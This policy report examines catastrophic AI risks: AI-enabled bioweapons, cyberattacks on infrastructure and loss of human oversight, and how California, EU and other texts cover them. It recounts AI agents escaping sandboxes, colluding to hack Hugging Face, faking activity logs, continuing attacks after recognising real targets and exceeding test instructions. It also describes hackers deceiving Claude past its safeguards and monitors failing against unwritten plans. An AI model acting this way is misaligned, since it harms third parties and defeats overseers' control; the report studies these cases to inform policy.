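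The line between knowledge and skill is also less clear than the objection assumes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many novices failed because they followed wrong advice, which better models can correct. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis, according to which experts overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier. Some attackers, such as disgruntled scientists, already have the practical skill and lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field.

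Automation could weaken the barrier further. The review describes one set of experiments in which a language model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble harmless DNA correctly. Such equipment would reduce the manual skill an attacker needs, but the attacker would still need access to it.

The sceptics are most persuasive on remedies. If difficulty obtaining materials and equipment stops most attackers, governments should control access to them at least as carefully as they regulate models. DNA suppliers are an obvious place to start, because a digital design has to become physical material before it can hurt anyone. Many suppliers screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, but AI can now design different sequences that work in a similar way. Better screening would protect the public against open-weight models, specialised design tools and attackers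 who never use AI, none of which a law on frontier developers can fully cover.

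## Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Governments have fewer chances to stop a cyberattack than a biological attack, because a cyberattack requires only a computer, a connection and a software flaw, while a biological weapon requires materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. But defenders can sometimes repair a software flaw within hours, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best.

US federal law defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that losing them would debilitate the country's security, economy, public health or safety. The government sorts them into 16 sectors, which include energy, water and healthcare, but also commercial facilities such as casinos and shopping centres. An attack on critical infrastructure in this official sense can therefore be quite minor, such as an ordinary cybercrime in which a gang locks a casino's booking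 system and demands a ransom.

### What makes an attack catastrophic

Catastrophic attacks differ from ordinary cybercrime in their physical effects, how failures spread between systems, and how long recovery takes. If a thief steals a million card numbers, banks can cancel the cards and refund the losses. An attack that cuts off a city's electricity also stops water pumps, traffic lights and, once their batteries run down, mobile phone masts. Hospitals have generators, but the lorries that bring their fuel need depots with working pumps. If the attack also wrecks large transformers, the grid operator may wait more than a year for replacements, because manufacturers build them to order.

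The NotPetya attack of June 2017 spread widely without the use of AI. Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian tax software. Within hours it had reached foreign companies that merely had an office in Ukraine and made their computers unusable. Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping containers, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and lorries queued outside port terminals that could no longer process them. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

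Even so, NotPetya was far from the worst case. It destroyed data and halted trade, but it did not burn out power equipment, and nobody has confirmed any deaths from it. A similar attack might still exceed California's $1 billion damage threshold. The drug maker Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, although part of that was for lost business, which probably wouldn't count toward the threshold.

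### A crew that blacks out a city

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, named attacks on critical infrastructure, a term it defined much as federal law does. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the clause as covering damage "through a model providing precise instructions" for such an attack. The final text also covered a model that carried out the attack itself.

SB 53 doesn't mention infrastructure. It covers a cyberattack on any target, but only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Leaving out infrastructure avoids disputes over whether a target, such as a tax software company, counts as critical. The European code uses the term "cyber offence" for the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. Under the code, a model can pose this risk by making attacks easier for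 more people to carry out or by making them more damaging.

The three texts treat the following hypothetical attack very differently. Four criminals work for six weeks with a frontier model, which finds flaws in a grid operator's systems and writes the software to exploit them. The criminals choose the city, check each step and start the attack themselves on a January night. The power stays off for five days, 70 people die, and the damaged equipment costs $600 million to replace.

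SB 1047 would almost certainly have covered this attack, because the damage exceeds its $500 million threshold. According to the summary, judges would probably ask whether the attackers could have caused the harm without the model, so the developer's best defence would have been to dispute causation. That defence would have been weak in 2024, but by late 2026 a developer could point to capable open-weight models that the attackers could have downloaded instead.

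Under SB 53, the attack passes the casualty threshold but probably doesn't count as catastrophic, because four people supervised it. Human oversight normally makes an AI system safer, but here the overseers are the criminals, and the more closely they watch the model, the less likely the law is to apply. A court might decide that supervision by criminals isn't "meaningful", but nothing in the statute's definitions supports that reading. The clause on models that evade their developer's control doesn't obviously cover the attack either, because if the crew tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, the crew, rather than the model, evaded the developer's control.

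The gap may be a drafting accident. In the act's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature expressed concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave AI-enabled hacking as an example. The weapons clause does cover malicious use, since it requires only expert-level help. If the same four people had used the same model to make a nerve agent, its help would have counted no matter how closely they supervised it. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same gap.

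The European code covers the crew most clearly. Before release, the developer should have assessed how much its model would help people like these, and the code sets no minimum number of deaths for this requirement. The code is less clear about how soon the developer must report the attack. Its shortest deadline, two days, is for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and a blackout that ends after five days may not be irreversible. The developer would still have to report the deaths, but on a longer deadline.

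If the criminals had given the model a goal on Friday evening and left it to work alone until Sunday, SB 53 would apply because nobody would have supervised the attack. The law therefore covers more attacks as models become able to work alone for longer.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

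Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and then stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. At its busiest, the model made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could match. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a stolen secret. Anthropic regarded these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

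The hackers sought data, and Anthropic reported no physical damage, so the campaign fell far below California's severity threshold. But it shows how hard it would be to apply SB 53's oversight test to a more destructive attack run in the same way. A developer would say that people who pick the target and approve the main steps exercise meaningful oversight. The Attorney General could answer that nobody can supervise several actions a second, and that half a dozen approvals leave nearly all the conduct to the model. Both arguments are reasonable, and the statute doesn't settle which is correct.

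### Network tests from April to December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber ability partly by the length of task it can complete alone with 80% reliability, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This change raises the projected growth in task length over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested that spring, exceeded the faster trend.

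Longer tests use what AISI calls cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a small, weakly defended company network with a 32-step route that its designers left for the model to find. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or a power station. "Zero Energy", the hardest, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

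| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

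The Mythos and GPT-5.5 figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had beaten Zero Energy, a much better defended network, without human help. AISI had spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for longer.

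GPT-6.2 Astra was also much cheaper than its predecessor. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, an attacker could afford many failures. If only one attempt in 20 worked against real companies, and failures cost as much as successes, each break-in would cost about $3,400.

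Several test conditions made the models' task easier. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network, so the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

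AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do. The models also did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

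Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more mixed picture because its hardest tests use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the challenges Irregular classed as easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at between 14% and 17% in each of these classes. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite", so some real targets were still beyond GPT-6 Astra, though its successor may do better.

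Cooling Tower is older but may be the more relevant range for a city's power supply. Breaking into a utility's office network doesn't cut the power, because an attacker still has to reach the equipment that controls the current and know what to do with it. Zero Energy tested a hardened office network and Cooling Tower tested industrial controls, but neither had live defenders. On a well-run grid, an attacker would face all three. The evidence for AI-run attacks on ordinary companies is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an AI-run blackout. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still warns, in the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

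### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner never intended. Attackers and defenders do the same work to find one. A defender then reports the flaw to the software's maker, who sends customers a correction, called a patch, while an attacker keeps the flaw secret and uses it. An AI developer can't remove a model's ability to find flaws without also making it worse at fixing them, and probably worse at writing secure software.

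Anthropic used this argument after the espionage campaign to justify building and releasing Claude, even though models can be misused on such a scale. It said that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. Defenders plainly do need these abilities, but the argument is convenient for a company that sells the model, and it doesn't show that attackers and defenders benefit equally.

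Defenders benefited from AI in 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, received more than a thousand patches for flaws in one month. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

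Three weeks later, the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with hacking software that security testers had originally written for defence. They were exploiting only old weaknesses, but more of them, faster and at lower cost.

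In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI favours attackers for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely. In a hospital, for example, a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down the patient records system causes the same disruption as an attack, so managers will want a person to approve each change. An attacker may not care if their own agent crashes the system by mistake.

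### Access limits or faster repair

Some people would restrict who can use the most capable models. OpenAI does this to some extent. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky security work, and that it gives a version that refuses less only to security users it has approved. Others think some people will always get around such limits, and that governments would protect more people by helping them fix software faster.

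Both sides have good evidence. The Chinese group got past Claude's safeguards by deceiving it about the purpose of the work, and the trade in resold access shows that other attackers get around account checks too. Open-weight models have no such checks, and their lag on cyber tasks is only four to seven months. On the other hand, AISI measured that lag and warned that it could not be used to predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, one of the leading open models, trailed the best closed American models on cyber tasks. If an ability as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra's takes longer to spread, restricting access to it will gain more time.

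The value of that head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose trusted defenders get a model five months before attackers have one as good. They immediately find a flaw in a water company's control software, and the manufacturer takes one month to write a patch. The company installs patches only during its annual maintenance, eight months after the patch is ready. The flaw is therefore fixed nine months after its discovery, but attackers can find it after five, which leaves the company exposed for four months. A head start of ten months would remove that exposure, as would installing the patch four months after it is ready instead of eight.

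In this example the two policies are substitutes, but a government has more control over maintenance schedules than over the length of the head start. Maintenance schedules depend on the company and its regulator, while the head start depends on rival developers, some of them in China, and on whether anyone steals or leaks a model. Faster repair is the better long-term investment because it also protects against people who use open models or no AI at all, and they seem to be behind most of the attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn.

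After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A software company can patch that quickly, but an operator of 20-year-old pumps often can't, because a restart interrupts the water supply and the manufacturer may no longer exist. For that operator, disconnecting the pumps from the internet may be the only quick defence, and keeping the strongest models away from attackers for a few more months is valuable. Access limits can also hurt the same operator if they reserve the best defensive tools for large, well-connected firms. The UK government is testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, but a small water company has no comparable team.

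### The export controls of June 2026

The United States tried a much blunter access limit in June. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, traces the episode to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking ability. On 12 June, ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models. Giving a foreign person access counted as a transfer, wherever that person was and even if they worked for Anthropic.

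The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality on that scale, so it had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, including Americans, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press reported that the permission covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Both models were available again on 1 July, Lawfare reported in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

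Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented, and its legal basis was doubtful. Export rules were written for things that cross a border or pass to a foreigner, such as a machine or a technical drawing. A user of a hosted model receives only its answers, and the answers to future questions don't exist yet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the Commerce Department's own export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The bureau could in theory have put the models on its list of controlled items. But the category that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

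The government had a serious reason to worry, since Mythos Preview had just become the first model to complete AISI's attack simulations. But nationality is a poor predictor of who will attack a power station. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using the models while barring a Canadian engineer defending a shared electricity grid. For 19 days it also deprived some defenders of a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could still use open models and anything they had already learned.

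The trusted-partner list was a more sensible approach, and it resembles what OpenAI now does voluntarily. Its main weakness was that the standard behind it was secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the original order, and that Anthropic said it cited only "national security authorities". Alan Rozenshtein argues, in a Lawfare article summarised by Small Wars Journal, that US officials can now shut down a frontier model for security reasons, but that no consistent law specifies when to do so or what test to apply. Other developers could not tell from the episode which test result would lead to them receiving the same letter, or which safeguards would prevent it.

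## Loss of human oversight of AI systems

Export controls and account checks limit who can use a powerful model, but they don't help if its own developer can't control it. Loss of oversight, which most official texts call loss of control, is the most disputed of the catastrophic risk categories. Some researchers think it could end human civilization, while others see it mainly as a problem of careless engineering.

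### Malfunction, evasion and gradual handover

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand across a city. The agent misreads a faulty sensor and cuts off power to a district. Engineers notice, take over by hand and restore the power within an hour. The outage could still kill someone, but it is an ordinary malfunction because the engineers never lost the ability to step in.

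Suppose an AI agent balances a power grid, and engineers have to approve every large change it makes, which slows it down. The agent starts making changes without approval and leaves them out of its log. The power stays on, and the agent may even balance the grid better than before, but it is evading the engineers who oversee it.

In another version, the agent breaks no rules. Its recommendations are nearly always right, so the engineers approve them without checking. After 15 years, everyone who could balance the grid by hand has retired. The directors can still order staff to switch the agent off, but they never will because that would black out the city, so their authority over the agent is now only formal.

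Chin distinguishes harms caused by a model's failures from harms caused by its competence. Better models should malfunction less but may be better at evading oversight, so progress in AI doesn't reduce both dangers. Chin also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. Separating them makes sense because an off switch, the obvious protection against a sudden loss, does little against a gradual one.

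A malfunction can lead to a loss of oversight. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish "pure malfunctions" from misalignment, in which a system's aims or behaviour depart from what people want. They argue that pure malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved misalignment, and could cause a loss of control once AI systems had enough access to important infrastructure. They think society would very likely face such a threat at some point. If the yearly chance stayed constant, that would be almost certain over a long enough period, since a 1% chance each year adds up to about 63% over a century. But the yearly chance can fall, as it has for airline accidents, which the industry has made far less frequent.

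*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known account of how humans could lose oversight gradually. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers and taxpayers. If AI systems did most of the work, that incentive would weaken, even if no system ever disobeyed and each decision to replace workers made sense at the time.

One objection is that people would still vote and own property, and could stop handing over work to AI systems if they disliked the results. Those who worry about disempowerment reply that any company or country that stopped would lose out to rivals that didn't. Competition often works this way, but democracies have banned profitable practices, such as child labour, once enough voters objected. SB 53 doesn't cover this danger, because the harm wouldn't come from a single incident and a system that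 follows every instruction isn't evading human control.

### Grades of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt, which includes stopping both the AI system and any harmful process it has started. If a system released a pathogen, engineers might shut the system down within an hour, but the epidemic would continue. The grades are:

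- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They started with the $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in a 2011 assessment to identify national-level cyberattacks on data, and adjusted it for inflation. California's damage threshold is close to this figure.

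The grades are useful because they stop people from using one phrase for both a deleted file and human extinction, but the evidence behind them is thin. The researchers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction. Few scenarios described persistence in any detail, so the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both damage and persistence. Their graph therefore can't show an event that does little damage but is hard to stop.

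### How official texts define it

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". "Evading" implies active behavior, so an agent that misread a sensor probably wouldn't qualify. Because the clause says "or user", read literally it also covers a model that disobeys a criminal user, even if its developer approves.

The European code defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition covers losing that ability for any reason, so it can include malfunctions. Stix and colleagues point out that it may already describe products on the market. One coding system deleted an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, so its user evidently couldn't direct it reliably.

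The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, uses a much narrower definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The coding system's user regained control easily, so that case does not qualify. Loss of control in this sense has probably never happened, although the European definition covers faults that already occur in ordinary software.

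A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has an even broader definition. It includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which could cover a bank's chatbot that helps a customer write a poem.

The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". This wording describes properties that a model can have before anyone loses control of it, and it distinguishes what the model can do from what it tends to do.

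### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

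The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems, chiefly Hugging Face's, for answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Their instructions were to hack the targets in the test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent paused after writing in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. By that point some agents were following each other's instructions instead of OpenAI's.

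Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had already contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident".

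The reported harm was modest. The agents accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several of the credentials its services use. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Neither company reported any injuries.

While investigating the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead.

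Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only a short period ending on 13 July, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. OpenAI therefore remains the main source on its own failure to act earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant.

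### Other incidents that summer

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Each time, the prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

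The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four of its runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the systems were real, but it continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. It wrote in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

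Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That is fair for most of the runs, since the company had given the models false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after working out in its reasoning that the information was false.

Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case from Anthropic in September. Mission Local mentions other cases at Meta and a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report from May, before the July intrusion, that documented 44 incidents from four developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some tried to hide what they had done.

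### Cyberattack, loss of oversight or both

The intrusion at Hugging Face was a cyberattack because of what the agents did to the company. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said people would probably call the same act dangerous cyber-espionage if a foreign state had done it. The intrusion was also a loss of oversight, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target or knew about the attack while it was happening. Neither label applies when an agent breaks into a simulated network on instruction, as in the UK institute's tests.

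Policymakers should classify the case as both a cyberattack and a loss of oversight, because each label draws attention to different fixes. Hugging Face had to fix its software and replace its credentials, as it would have after any break-in. OpenAI had to improve its containment and monitoring, and decide who could stop a test. A government that classified the case only as a cyberattack might never examine OpenAI's part in it.

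Whether the intrusion was catastrophic, or even a loss of control, depends on the text:

| Text | Does the intrusion fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Conduct yes, harm no | An unsupervised attack and an evasion, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| European code, loss of control | Yes | OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents, and the definition has no minimum harm |
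| Seoul statement | Probably | The agents showed both capability and propensity, but ministers didn't define "severe" |
| International AI Safety Report | No | OpenAI regained control |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (not law) | Yes | The agents operated beyond their intended scope |

California did not require a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody reported an injury, so the intrusion didn't count as a reportable loss of control under the rules described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It might still have been reportable as deception, because METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

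KQED gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is debatable, because the law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt.

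Even a minor incident can be evidence of a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The same agents might have attacked a hospital if the answers they were looking for had seemed to be on its servers. After such an incident, a developer can hardly claim in its next assessment that the danger is unforeseeable.

Judged by its cost, the intrusion was a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale, but it was harder to stop than that label suggests. Although OpenAI rebuilt the affected software in early July, agents had regained internet access by 8 July.

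### Why capability and propensity need different tests

A capability test measures whether a model can do something. Testers should therefore remove its safeguards, give it plenty of time and ask it directly, because one clear success proves the ability. A propensity test measures how often the model does the thing without being asked, so testers should use the safeguards and instructions that real users would have and run the test a great many times.

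In an Anthropic test of an early Mythos model in April, a researcher challenged the model to get out of an isolated system and send a message. It did, which demonstrated capability. It then went further than the challenge required and found a way to the wider internet, which is evidence of propensity.

OpenAI's test in July was meant to measure capability, with reduced safeguards, so its results exaggerate what an ordinary customer's agent would do. The company later measured the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in the same set of tasks and found that it could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use. The models' ability to do so presumably hadn't changed.

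Even a rare tendency to evade controls matters when millions of people use a model. If agents try this in 1 out of 10,000 runs and a company handles 5 million runs a day, there will be 500 attempts a day, and still five a day if the rate falls a hundredfold.

Testers also struggle to rule out rare behaviour. If they see no attempts in 30,000 runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000, the rate that would produce 500 attempts a day. A clean result is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, though Mythos 5 behaved worse when it mistook the real internet for a test.

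The word "or" in the Seoul statement is therefore sensible. A model that can evade oversight but never tries may start trying after further training or when a criminal tells it to. If a model often tries and always fails, the next version may succeed.

### The argument for a possible catastrophe

People who expect loss of oversight to cause a catastrophe usually rely on four claims: AI systems pursue goals, some goals conflict with being stopped, the systems will become too capable for humans to supervise, and a failure may be irreversible.

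The argument about AI systems' goals requires only that a system keep steering towards an outcome when something blocks the way, whether or not it has desires. OpenAI's agents did this for days. Sceptics object to talk of goals because a language model produces text and wants nothing. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the agents had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that the way out was to cheat.

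Many of the agents already had the correct answers but kept attacking because they had misjudged how the test would be marked. Anthropic saw no evidence in its own cases that a model was pursuing an independent goal. The incidents support a modest version of the claim, that agents pursue the goals people give them, sometimes by means that people would forbid.

An agent's goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. Developers can train a system to accept shutdown, but training can also accidentally teach it to resist. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often during one training run, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. The July intrusion is only indirect evidence about resistance to shutdown, because it mainly involved limits on communication and internet access.

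The claim about supervision is harder to judge. People don't need to be cleverer than an AI system to supervise it if it is well contained, and one AI system can monitor another. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had similar monitoring at the time but hadn't applied it to these tests. This suggests that supervision was possible and that the company neglected it. But the monitoring relies on reading the agents' written reasoning, so it would fail against a system that could plan an attack without writing the plan down. OpenAI also improved its detection with hindsight that it won't have next time.

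The main objection to the fourth claim is that people have so far reversed every known failure. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model chiefly responsible, but it could do so because it still controlled the computers on which the model ran. If a system copied itself to machines that nobody could find, its developer could not recall it, just as developers cannot recall an open-weight release. One of the outside investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That could prove true if later systems hide their behaviour better, but nobody can know yet.

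A catastrophe requires all four claims to hold, so small differences of opinion multiply. Someone who gives them probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 10%, each assuming the ones before it, gets a 2% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives them 90%, 70%, 70% and 30% gets about 13%. The second estimate is more than six times the first, although the two people differ much less on each claim. This is much of the reason well-informed people disagree so widely about this category.

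### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the usual picture of superhuman systems escaping control. They expect people to remain in control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access. They doubt that anyone would give a system power over something important before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations needed time to adapt. They would rather make society resilient to accidents than restrict the technology.

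The summer's incidents support their view on remedies. OpenAI responded with better isolation, more monitoring and clearer rules on who can stop a test, all of which are familiar from safety engineering in other industries. For its most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The incidents fit less well with the idea that people decide how much power a system gets, because the agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses also doesn't protect against accidents inside an AI company, where staff run the newest models first. Treating AI as a normal technology is a good guide to how companies should behave, but OpenAI had not behaved that way before July.

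### Why it is so hard to measure

Researchers cannot test a permanent loss of control the way they test other risks. For biological weapons they can run a trial with novices, and for cyberattacks they can build a network and count the successful break-ins. For loss of control, they have to reason from small failures to large ones without knowing whether the large ones would follow the same pattern. The scenarios for which Stix and colleagues could estimate costs start at $30 billion. Nothing in the accounts of the summer's incidents suggests losses on that scale, and there is almost no evidence about failures of intermediate size.

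The count of small failures is also unreliable. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion into its systems, and Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. SB 53 didn't require any of these disclosures. A company that reports many incidents may therefore be less safe than its rivals, or just more thorough and honest.

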